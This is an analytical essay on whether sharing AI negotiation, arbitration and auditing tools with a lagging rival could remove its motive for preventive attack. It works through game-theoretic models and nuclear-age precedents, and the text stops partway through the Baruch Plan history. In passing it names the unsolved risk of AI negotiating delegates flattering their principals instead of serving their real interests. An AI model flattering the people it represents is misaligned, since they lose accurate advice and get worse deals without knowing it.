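# Sharing AI bargaining and verification tools with rivals to remove the motive for preventive attack

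## Why a lead in AI bargaining tools could provoke an attack, and what sharing is meant to change

Negotiators have to find terms that both sides can accept, and afterwards each side has to check that the other keeps to them. AI can now do parts of both jobs. Bargaining tools are AI systems that plan or conduct a negotiation, mediate between the parties, or arbitrate their disputes. Verification tools are AI systems and instruments that check whether a party is keeping an agreement. These tools could help rivals settle disputes they cannot settle today, but they could also give one side an edge over everyone it deals with.

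Suppose one state or company, the leader, gets well ahead in these tools. A rival with worse tools, the laggard, may expect to get worse terms as the gap widens. It may then decide on a preventive attack, using force or sabotage now because it expects to be weaker later. One proposed remedy is for the leader to give the laggard access to the tools before the gap grows. Whether this would help depends on how long the laggard expects the access to last, since the leader could promise to share while its lead is small and go back on the promise once the lead is large. The offer is credible only if the laggard believes the leader will still honour it when the leader would gain by breaking it.

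### What the tools would do

In April 2026, Owen Cotton-Barratt and three colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, described such tools in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. "Coordination tech" is their name for AI that helps groups find deals and hold each other to them. They added "defense-favoured" because the same software could help a price-fixing cartel or coup plotters, so they think it risky to speed up the field indiscriminately.

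In Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation, each party has an AI delegate that reads the background documents, questions its principal about what matters most, works out a strategy, and goes back to the principal when something important comes up. The delegates talk through a neutral mediator system. A trusted third party runs the mediator or, where the stakes are higher, cryptography secures it and anyone can read its code. The mediator receives private information from each side, keeps it from the other, and looks for deals that both would welcome. Impossibility theorems imply that a party will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, so the designers can only try to make such occasions rare or hard to spot. According to the sketch, people can start experimenting with current systems in low-stakes settings. The security that a high-stakes negotiation needs does not exist yet, and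 nobody has solved the problem of training a delegate to pursue its principal's deeper interests instead of flattering the principal.

In AI arbitration, the parties to a contract would agree in advance to send disputes to an AI adjudicator, which would extract the key terms and ask both sides to confirm its reading. When a dispute arose, it would collect documents and messages, interview the parties, simulate a debate between reasonable views of the case and give a ruling with reasons. The ruling could trigger a payment from an escrow account, and a party that disliked it could pay for a human review. Language models can already do basic versions of most of this. However, they lack sound judgement in high-stakes cases and a way to weigh conflicting digital evidence about physical events, and no one can show that they are as neutral as the full version requires. According to Forethought,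 a ruling is useful only if courts enforce it or the contract enforces itself. Rival states have no court above them, so they would need self-enforcing contracts.

The verification tool in the sketches is an AI auditor, meant to let organisation A prove something about its work to organisation B without showing B its files. The two hire the auditor together and agree on the questions it must answer. It reads all of A's data, requests anything that seems to be missing, and writes a report for both sides. The report gives its conclusions and its confidence that A showed it everything and did not try to distort the result. The auditor's servers then delete the data. More ambitious versions would use hardware that proves which program is running and that nothing leaks out. In a Forethought podcast, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar discuss applying the idea to automated arms inspection.

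Rival governments would want this tool most, but it is among the furthest from being ready. The Forethought paper calls it technologically difficult, because the valuable uses require it to be very reliable even when an organisation may be doctoring its own records, perhaps with AI. The paper suggests starting with legal and financial audits and supply chains.

They write little about unequal access. They list "earlier and/or better access" for some actors as one way these tools could shift the balance of power, but decline to say whether such shifts would be good or bad overall. They also say that negotiation and arbitration tools may need a lot of computing power, which favours the rich, and that a tool that finds weak points in charters, voting rules or treaty provisions could do harm if few people have it, since its owners can exploit a weakness as easily as repair it. They do not discuss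 whether a rival who is left behind might attack.

### Whether better tools win better terms

Small market experiments suggest that stronger AI models negotiate better deals. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had agents running on its Claude models trade belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. The agents struck 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal*. In a secret parallel trial, the company gave some people Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model at the time, and others Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with the stronger model got objectively better deals, and The Decoder adds that those with the weaker one did not know they were losing out. A rival with weaker bargaining tools that knows of this result cannot treat its own satisfaction with a deal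 as evidence that the deal was fair.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated consumer sales, where larger models in Alibaba's Qwen family got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested the flagship models of rival companies against each other in supply-chain bargaining. As a seller, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 33.6% of the value at stake against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and 21.0% against Google's Gemini-3-Pro. The split shifted by 7 to 18 percentage points depending on the choice of provider, and by about 35 depending on how patient the two sides were. A better program therefore helps, but less than being able to wait, which is a problem for a laggard that believes time is on the leader's side.

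### Fighting now or waiting

War is destructive, so two sides that know how a war would go should be able to find a division that leaves both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) explains why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and reason to bluff about them. Another, which gives rise to preventive attacks, is that one side may be unable to commit to a deal that both prefer to war.

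In Fearon's model, two sides divide something worth 1 in every period, forever. In each period the rising side (the leader) demands a share, and the declining side (the laggard) either accepts what remains or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. Let p_now be the laggard's chance of winning today, and p_later its chance once the leader's advantage has matured. Let c be the laggard's cost of war per period, and let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the future. If the laggard attacks today, it can expect an average of p_now − c per period.

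What can it expect if it waits? Today the leader can give up the entire prize to keep the peace. That is worth 1 to the laggard and counts for (1 − d). From tomorrow the leader is stronger and will leave the laggard just enough to make fighting unattractive, which is p_later − c, and this counts for d. So the laggard attacks if

p_now − c > (1 − d)·1 + d·(p_later − c)

The right-hand side already contains the largest concession that the leader can make today. If the inequality still holds, no generosity in the present will prevent the attack, because most of what the laggard stands to lose lies in later periods, and the leader cannot tie its own hands for those. (Fearon writes the condition from the rising side's point of view, as dP₂ − P₁ > C(1 − d)², where P₁ and P₂ are the rising side's chances of winning and C is the laggard's one-off cost of war. Setting c = C(1 − d) turns one form into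 the other.)

In this model, both sides judge each other's strength and motives correctly, and the laggard need not expect the leader ever to attack it. Fearon says the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. The model therefore suits bargaining tools, which are used only to settle the terms of a peace. His example is 1914, when German leaders watched Russia's army grow and feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but the promise was not worth proposing, because once Russia was strong enough, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy. Fearon thinks this logic made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, though he does not claim that it caused the war by itself.

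*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) generalised the result. Peace creates a surplus, equal to what there is to divide minus what each side could secure for itself by fighting. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than this surplus from one period to the next. In Powell's version of the preventive case, war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. If that fraction is a tenth and both sides care a great deal about the future, a shift of just over 11 percentage points in the probability of winning is enough to cause a breakdown. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, because the same total shift spread over many periods may never exceed the surplus in any one of them, and the two sides can then keep adjusting their bargain. A leader might therefore remove the motive for attack by slowing its advance over the laggard, without giving up the lead.

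A preemptive attack, unlike a preventive one, is made because the attacker thinks the other side is about to strike. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would do best by shooting the other in the back. If attacking first improves the odds of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from war, at least one side would do better by attacking, whatever peaceful division they agreed on. Sharing a tool changes what a laggard expects of the future, but it doesn't reduce the advantage of attacking first. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. Writers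 on AI often say "preemptive" when they mean preventive.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the laggard has an even chance of winning today (p_now = 0.5) and a one-in-five chance later (p_later = 0.2). War reduces its payoff by 0.1, and d = 0.9. Attacking now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the laggard. Waiting is worth only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.19, even if the leader concedes everything today, so the laggard attacks.

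If the leader shares its tools, the laggard's later chance of winning falls only to 0.45. Waiting is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.415, slightly more than the 0.4 from attacking, so the laggard waits if it believes the access will last. If it instead thinks the access will last with probability q, and that otherwise its chance will drop back to 0.2 when it is too late to respond, waiting is worth 0.415q + 0.19(1 − q). This reaches 0.4 only when q is about 0.93, so a laggard that is 90% sure the access will last still does better by attacking.

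| What the laggard expects | Later chance of winning | Value of waiting | Value of attacking now | Confidence needed to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | – |
| Access that closes most of the gap | 0.45 | 0.415 | 0.40 | about 93% |
| Access that closes the whole gap | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.40 | about 78% |

The numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured them, but they show how the quantities trade off. In this example, sharing achieves nothing if it leaves the laggard with a later chance below about 0.43, however firmly the leader commits. More complete sharing lowers the confidence the laggard needs, though the laggard still has to be fairly sure.

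The result depends a good deal on d, the weight given to the future. Below d = 0.67, the laggard would not attack even without access, because the leader can offer it enough before the shift arrives. Shorter periods push d towards 1, so a lead that matures in months is more dangerous than the same lead maturing over decades. The cost of war matters less than one might expect. If it triples to 0.3, attacking is still worth more to the laggard than not attacking, at 0.2 against 0.1, because a costly war also weakens the laggard's bargaining position in every later negotiation. The motive to attack disappears only when the cost reaches about 0.4.

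This argument is hard to apply to bargaining tools, because p is the chance of winning a war and a negotiating program does not fight. In Fearon's model, moreover, the leader already drives the hardest possible bargain, leaving the laggard exactly what it would expect to get by fighting, so a better negotiator could not gain any more. If the tools only improved the leader's negotiating, the laggard's chance of winning a war would stay at 0.5. It could refuse a bad deal next year and fight then with the same odds, so it would have no reason to attack now.

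The model therefore applies only if the tools shift bargaining power by worsening what happens to the laggard when talks fail. A leader that can make and police complicated deals easily could assemble a larger coalition and keep it together, or settle its other quarrels and concentrate on this one. It could also draw away the laggard's partners with better offers. Verification tools might tell it more about the laggard's forces than the laggard can learn about its own. These routes are plausible, and the Forethought paper also predicts that some actors who find it hard to coordinate today could gain disproportionately. But the experiments with second-hand snowboards and supply contracts do not test any of these routes. The case for sharing as a way to prevent war depends on how far a lead in bargaining tools would shift the odds of a conflict, which is unknown.

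### Forms that sharing could take

Fearon suggested a remedy. The commitment problem may weaken, he wrote, if the sources of military power "can reliably be transferred between states", and a rising state can then have an incentive to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. He interpreted the old European practice of compensation this way, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its neighbours gain some too. Sharing software is harder to make reliable than ceding land, because access to software can end overnight, whereas land has to be taken back by force.

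Sharing could take several forms, which differ mainly in how hard it is for the leader to back out. The easiest to reverse is revocable access, in which the laggard uses the leader's own models over a network and the leader can cut it off. In a staged transfer, the leader hands over the technology, or control of it, in steps, each conditional on the last. In joint development, the two sides build the tool together, so each knows how it works and keeps a copy. In access escrow, a third party holds a copy and releases it to the laggard on agreed conditions. In a bond escrow, the leader deposits something valuable with a third party and forfeits it if it breaks its promise, which gives it an incentive to keep that promise. It matters a great deal who has the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer.

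Having its own copy also helps a laggard trust the tool. A laggard would be unwise to rely on a negotiating delegate or an auditor that the leader had trained and could alter at will. Access to a tool it cannot inspect might leave the laggard no better off than before.

Sharing is also dangerous for the leader, because whatever strengthens the laggard's position in peace may strengthen it in war. Powell discusses this problem for things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights. Conceding them weakens the side that gives them up and invites further demands. In later work that Powell summarises, Fearon showed that the two sides can still avoid war by moving in small steps, if each concession changes the odds of winning a war only a little. The danger arises when a single transfer changes those odds sharply. According to Powell, the change has to be fairly large if war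 destroys a fixed share of the prize. Handing over a complete set of model weights at once looks more like a large change of this kind than a small step.

Very little has been written about sharing these particular tools with a rival to remove its motive for attack. Forethought describes the tools but does not discuss this remedy, and Fearon and Powell explain the logic of such an attack but do not address AI. Judging the proposal therefore requires drawing on formal models of technology races, the several offers governments made in the nuclear age to share or pool a dangerous technology, and recent writing on access to AI in general, including work on how a leader might bind itself to restraint.

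Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues comes closest, though it concerns advanced AI as a whole. He describes three strategies for averting preventive attacks on AI projects: protecting the targets, threatening retaliation, and "reassure and reward". He mentions technology exchange and collaborative development between American and Chinese firms as part of the third. He is cautious about this strategy because reputations change slowly, foreign audiences believe actions over words, and benign intentions can change. Sharing technology may calm a rival, but it also tends to increase the rival's ability to attack. He thinks rewards work best when the benefits are continuing, depend on good behaviour, and come under an agreement designed to leave little temptation to break it. A single gift of software would not meet these conditions, and a subscription that the leader can cancel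 might not either.

### How likely a preventive attack over AI is

Analysts disagree widely about this risk, and most discuss it in relation to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence rather than bargaining tools. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and superintelligence would go far beyond that. A lead in bargaining and verification tools alone should alarm a rival less than a lead in either.

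In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's argument directly and sees a significant risk of war. He thinks it more than 50% likely that a country that develops superintelligence alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which nobody could punish it for breaking its earlier treaties. Other countries would foresee this. Delaney writes that if the leader could guarantee that it would share the economic gains and leave its neighbours alone, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war, but the offer is of little use to them without a credible commitment. A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance of such an advantage was below 10%. The two disagree about how far p_later would fall, and the likelihood of war depends on that.

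Fearon himself doubts that his model applies here. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, thirty years after the original article, he argues that AGI would not undo the effects of nuclear weapons. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, which would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. A perfect missile defence would be harder still, since the other side could smuggle bombs in or multiply its decoys. So even a country with an enormous economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one, and its power to coerce would be limited. He concludes that the fear of a rival's sudden "wonder weapons" does not justify preemptive attacks. In the model's terms, a nuclear-armed laggard keeps its later bargaining position, and a war it started could do it more harm than the prize is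 worth. The argument does not apply to a laggard without nuclear weapons, and it has little bearing on sabotage between companies.

Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe. A disarming attack on a nuclear rival may be impossible, but a government could still act out of fear that a competitor is about to acquire the means for one. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, warns that a state in that position may feel compelled to strike first. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when each side has to guess how far the other has got, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Sharing verification tools early could shorten this period of guessing, but it would not by itself solve the commitment problem, which in Fearon's model persists even when both sides know everything.

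There are also practical reasons to doubt that a lead would provoke an attack. RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* observes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. Mueller adds that China may not want to attack, and might prefer to let American firms go first, copy their work through espionage and put it to use faster. A lagging country that expects to steal the technology has the same reason to wait as one that expects to be given it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a different approach from sharing, which is to make the AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack.

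*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) compares three scenarios and judges the probability of war low in absolute terms. It finds that an attack is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, and the retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that finding. On this view, the likelier attacker is the leader, which strikes before the laggard can catch up. This is a problem for sharing, which addresses only the laggard's motive, because a leader prepared to fight for its monopoly is unlikely to give it up voluntarily.

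## A formal model in which the leader shares technology and the laggard stays out of the race

A leader has little reason to keep sharing once its rival can no longer hurt it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) looked for an arrangement that the leader would keep out of self-interest, without outside enforcement. In their model, the leader shares its older discoveries, and in return the laggard gives up its own research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs. The paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022, and no later version seems to have appeared. It deals with AI research in general, not with bargaining or verification tools.

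### The race

Two states each have a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole discoveries, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, both states decide whether to do research, which lowers a state's own payoff by 1. Research produces a discovery with a fixed probability, so the laggard can overtake the leader by luck. Research can also cause an accident or some other harm, which lowers both states' payoffs by the same amount, whoever caused it. At the end of the period, the state that is ahead may give the other some or all of the discoveries it lacks. Shared discoveries carry no accident risk because the leader has already tried them.

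Each discovery yields a benefit in every later period. The leader keeps the whole benefit of a discovery that only it has, and the two states split the benefit of one they share. The race ends when one state reaches transformative AI (TAI). Nobody knows how far off TAI is, so each new discovery at the frontier has the same small chance of reaching it. From then on, the winner receives a prize in every period and the loser incurs a penalty.

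Without a deal, both states may keep doing research until one of them reaches TAI, even if one is far behind. If discoveries are worth less, a state that falls too far behind stops doing research.

### The bargain

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader ever fails to share, or the laggard ever does research, the deal ends for good and both sides go back to racing. The leader does not have to share anything in the period when it reaches TAI.

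The leader gives up half the benefit of each discovery it shares. In return, it is certain to reach TAI first and avoids the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without doing the research, but gives up any chance of reaching TAI first.

In Stafford and Trager's main example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period and research succeeds 40% of the time. One frontier discovery in ten leads to TAI, which is worth 1 per period to the winner and -4 to the loser. Each state loses an average of 0.25 per period to accidents for every state doing research, and the weight on the future, d, is 0.95. A laggard that catches up by one discovery gains 0.45 per period, which adds up to 8.55 over all later periods. A period of research gives it an average gain of 0.4 × 8.55 = 3.42 and a loss of 1.25, including accidents, so it will keep doing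 research however far behind it is, unless the leader offers something better.

Solving the model with these values gives the margins below, in units of one period's research cost. The leader's margin is its gain from sharing when a handover is due.

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
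| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.1 | Laggard races |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 | Deal holds |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 | Leader stops sharing |
| 4 | 12% | +7.8 | −1.2 | Leader stops sharing |

The leader and the laggard both prefer a deal in which the leader shares technology and the laggard stays out of the race only when the gap between them is two steps. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. A laggard one step behind has too good a chance of winning to stay out, while a leader three steps ahead is safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself.

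It does not always occur. If discoveries are worth less, a large enough gap always prevents a race (the Hopeless Laggard effect). With the other values in the example unchanged, a distant laggard gives up on its own when a discovery is worth less than about 0.33 per period. Between 0.33 and 0.5, the leader will share at any distance because it wants to avoid the laggard's accidents. If discoveries are valuable enough, no gap allows a deal.

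Higher stakes can make agreement easier. If losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the deal in the example fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. A leader is therefore most likely to offer access while it still thinks it could lose, and it may never do so if it waits until its lead is secure.

### Why sharing can hold where payments fail

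If discoveries come quickly, the leader cannot keep the laggard out of the race just by paying it. Suppose a laggard ten discoveries behind would give up racing even if it got nothing. While the laggard accepts payments, it does no research, so each of the leader's discoveries widens the gap. When the gap reaches ten, the leader can stop paying because the laggard will stay out anyway. At a gap of nine, the laggard can see that the next discovery will end the payments. The few it can still expect are worth less than its last chance to race, so it starts racing. The leader expects this and has no reason to pay at a gap of eight, and the same reasoning rules out payments at every smaller gap. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

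When the leader shares knowledge, the gap between it and the laggard stays the same. The laggard could resume racing next year with the same chance of winning as today, so a leader that found sharing worthwhile today will find it worthwhile again. The laggard can believe the leader's promise to keep sharing because the leader's temptation to break it does not grow.

Sharing isn't always better than payments. If discoveries are rare, the last stage before the payments stop may last so long that the laggard is content to wait, and for some parameter values only payments work. Sharing works better when ordinary discoveries come fast but TAI is still a long way off, because the laggard then expects many years of shared knowledge before it loses the race.

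In a footnote, Stafford and Trager mention revocable access, for example through an API, as another way to compensate the laggard, but they do not model it. By their own logic, revocable access should fail for the same reason payments do. The laggard learns little from using the system, and if the leader cuts off access after some years, the laggard may be further behind than when it started.

### What each side could hide

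The model so far assumes that each side can see what the other is doing, but Stafford and Trager also tried two versions in which one side cannot. In the first, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. It cannot benefit from its findings without revealing the research, and an accident would also reveal it. For some parameter values the laggard gains by cheating, and the leader, expecting this, refuses the deal at the outset. The laggard does not gain by cheating if TAI is many periods away or accidents are likely or damaging, and the deal can then hold without inspection.

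In the second version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader has to hand over one discovery on a fixed schedule. If a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to give, the laggard cannot tell this from cheating, and the deal collapses even though neither side broke it. Such deals are possible in the model if the chance and the value of a discovery are both moderate and few discoveries lead to TAI. The draft does not examine what happens when neither side can see the other, as is usual between rivals.

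Stafford and Trager point out that a leader can only hide a discovery that it isn't selling, and they think this limits the problem. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a reason to take the problem more seriously. It models AI firms that have agreed to slow down, where a firm's new capabilities become visible and earn money only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive.

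Good verification tools could shorten that delay, which is a reason to share them before anything else. But they may not calm both sides. In another model, from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revealing rivals' capabilities leads states to compete less if they find they are far apart, but harder if they find they are close.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

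Stafford and Trager see the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as a real example of this bargain, with civilian nuclear technology corresponding to ordinary AI discoveries and the bomb to TAI. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many other countries, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within a decade, objected to a treaty that divided the world into haves and have-nots. The superpowers revised the text, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. Article IV now commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

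Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in the negotiations. They argue that the superpowers made concessions because some countries were close to a bomb, and that most of the others accepted because they were not too close. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also contributed, since many countries had a nuclear-armed protector.

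Dane Swango, one of the historians Stafford and Trager cite, rejects this reading. He argues that in 1968 the United States had not committed itself to helping countries that renounced the bomb, and that it also helped some countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that countries without nuclear weapons would not have signed without the promise of help. That seems right, but it does not show that help depended on compliance, as it does in the model. According to Rebecca Davis Gibbons, whom they also cite, most of the main suppliers began to require membership of non-proliferation agreements only after India's nuclear explosion in 1974. The model therefore fits practice after 1974 better than it fits the original treaty.

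Another objection is that civilian nuclear aid spread the ability to make weapons. Stafford and Trager cite studies by Matthew Kroenig, by Matthew Fuhrmann, and by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow as evidence that countries that received such aid were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. Fuhrmann also found that countries that joined the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme. Some of the link between aid and weapons may run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor.

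The objection applies to the model too. Stafford and Trager quote a 2004 UN report, which estimated that at least 40 countries could build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice if the treaty's constraints fell away. In the model, the laggard's ability to do this gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. If a transfer left the laggard harmless, the leader would be free to stop sharing, so a credible bargain requires the leader to accept some of this risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a companion draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that a laggard with little capability does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, so helping it catch up could remove a safeguard.

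The treaty is also weak evidence for a bargain that enforces itself, because outside bodies help enforce it. The IAEA can inspect and report but cannot punish, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains. Its board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or take military action. Inspectors also have physical material to look for, while critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that AI is intangible software, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

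### Bargaining over power itself

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) works out when a rising state could prevent a war through Fearon's remedy of giving away some of its new strength. The model begins with the same commitment problem, but the two states bargain over their capabilities as well as over territory. The capabilities they agree on determine each side's odds in a later war, so the rising state can hand over just enough to keep its own later demands tolerable. War never happens in this version, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been, because the rising state has given up the strength it would need to break its promise.

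States have made deals of this kind. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States limited a navy that was about to overtake Britain's and scrapped existing ships. In 1951, France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. German industry could keep growing, but France would get early warning of any move towards rearmament.

Chadefaux also describes how such bargains fail:

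- Knowledge, training and experience are hard to hand over. Chadefaux thinks this is less serious than it looks, because a state can adjust the material resources that make them useful. An AI leader might do the same with computer chips.
- Some capabilities come in lumps. A first nuclear weapon changes everything at once, so the rising state has to offer either too little or too much.
- Wealth is both a benefit and a source of power, so giving up power can mean giving up growth. War can follow if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one does.
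- A state that weakens itself to satisfy one rival is also weaker against all the others.
- Governments change, and voters or soldiers may resent the concession. In 1930 a would-be assassin attacked Japan's prime minister after he signed a naval agreement.

The fourth problem should be milder for software, because a leader that shares a program keeps its own copy, whereas a state that scraps a battleship no longer has it. The leader loses only its advantage over the recipient, as long as the recipient does not pass the program on.

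Concessions that can only be made in large lumps seem to be a worse problem. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, calculated how small the steps in a peaceful series of concessions have to be. In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. The state making demands can then take a further C(1 − d)² of the territory in each period without provoking a war, where C is the other side's one-off cost of fighting and d is the discount factor. If a war costs as much as one period's use of all the territory, and d is 0.9, each slice is 1%. If the territory had no military value, the same state could take 10% at once. States are slower to concede things that make a rival stronger, but they still concede them if each slice is small enough.

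The outcome of this slicing depends on how strongly resources affect the odds of winning. The two sides end up roughly equal if small gains barely change the odds, but the weaker side gradually loses almost everything if small gains change them a lot. If the odds jump at some point, as when an army crosses a river, the two sides may go to war. Nobody knows which case applies to AI bargaining tools, though a leader might avoid a jump by releasing them feature by feature.

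Sharing verification tools could help even if it transferred no power, judging by a later argument about power shifts that come from a state's own military investment. Monteiro summarises the argument, which he developed with Alexandre Debs, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*. If rivals could see the investment perfectly, there would be no war, because a state that knew it would be attacked would not invest. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about what the other side is building. This view is more hopeful than Fearon's, in which the commitment problem remains even with full information, but it applies only where the leader can choose to hold back.

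### From racing to attack

The states in Stafford and Trager's model cannot attack or sabotage each other. Stafford and Trager leave attacks and sabotage for future work, which is a large omission for a proposal meant to prevent attacks. Under their bargain, the laggard still loses the race and suffers the penalty forever. It accepts because it would probably lose anyway, but a laggard that could attack would have another option.

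The paper's example allows a rough estimate of how much sharing reduces the laggard's motive to attack. Suppose an attack would permanently stop both sides' research and leave them with what they already know. At a gap of two discoveries, the laggard is 4.7 worse off in a race than under such a freeze, and 2.4 worse off under the sharing deal. It would therefore attack if the harm to itself from attacking were less than 4.7 without the deal, or less than 2.4 with it, so sharing cuts the motive roughly in half. Lowering the laggard's penalty from 4 per period to about 3.7 would remove the rest, but the leader would have to keep its promise of a lower penalty after reaching TAI, when nobody could force it to.

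A laggard that keeps its ability to catch up may also be attacked for it. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, although Iran was a party to the NPT. According to The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, does not endorse the two governments' claims that Iran was about to build a bomb, but he criticises Iran for boasting that it had everything it needed for one.

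The leader has a reason to keep sharing bargaining and verification tools only while the laggard can credibly threaten to fight or to walk away from a bad deal. Sharing the tools preserves that threat only to the extent that it depends on them. If the leader's weapons or economy pull ahead, the leader will lose its reason to share, even if it has shared faithfully until then. The laggard also receives only older discoveries. An old reactor design still produces electricity, but an old verification tool may miss the newest ways of hiding things, and an old negotiating program may do badly against its successor.

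Finally, the model assumes that the two sides can count discoveries. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) criticises treating knowledge as a raw amount, since knowledge consists of evidence and a framework for interpreting it. A laggard might receive every document and still be unable to build the tool. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a set date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

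A rule that the laggard gets everything more than a year old is easy to check, but it holds the wrong measure of the lead constant. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now from how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. The rule fixes only the first. If research speeds up so that the leader makes four discoveries a year instead of two, the same one-year delay leaves the laggard four discoveries behind instead of two. In the example above, the leader would have stopped sharing by then.

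## Staged transfer: the Baruch Plan of 1946

The leader in Stafford and Trager's model shares only its older discoveries and stays ahead. In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give up its lead. It would hand over its atomic plants and knowledge to an international authority in stages, and dispose of its bombs once the authority was working. The Soviet Union, which was trying to build a bomb, would join the same authority and submit to the same controls. The two governments never agreed on who should go first, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

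### The American offer and the Soviet reply

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that a United Nations commission work on atomic control "by separate stages", each of which had to succeed before the next began. The Soviet Union accepted this wording in December. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, it accepted mainly because the Western governments agreed to tie the commission closely to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

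A State Department committee under Dean Acheson then asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could serve a weapons programme. Countries could do safer work under licence. The consultants did not trust inspection alone. If only the Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, any other such plant would be evidence of cheating.

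The Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would have most of them if the system broke down. The consultants estimated that a country that seized its local plant would still need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, and other countries could use that time to respond.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch kept the Authority, left more of the mining to private firms and added punishments that no country could veto. He described the revised plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, in the speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its production know-how, but only once a control system was working and the nations had set the punishments for breaking the rules.

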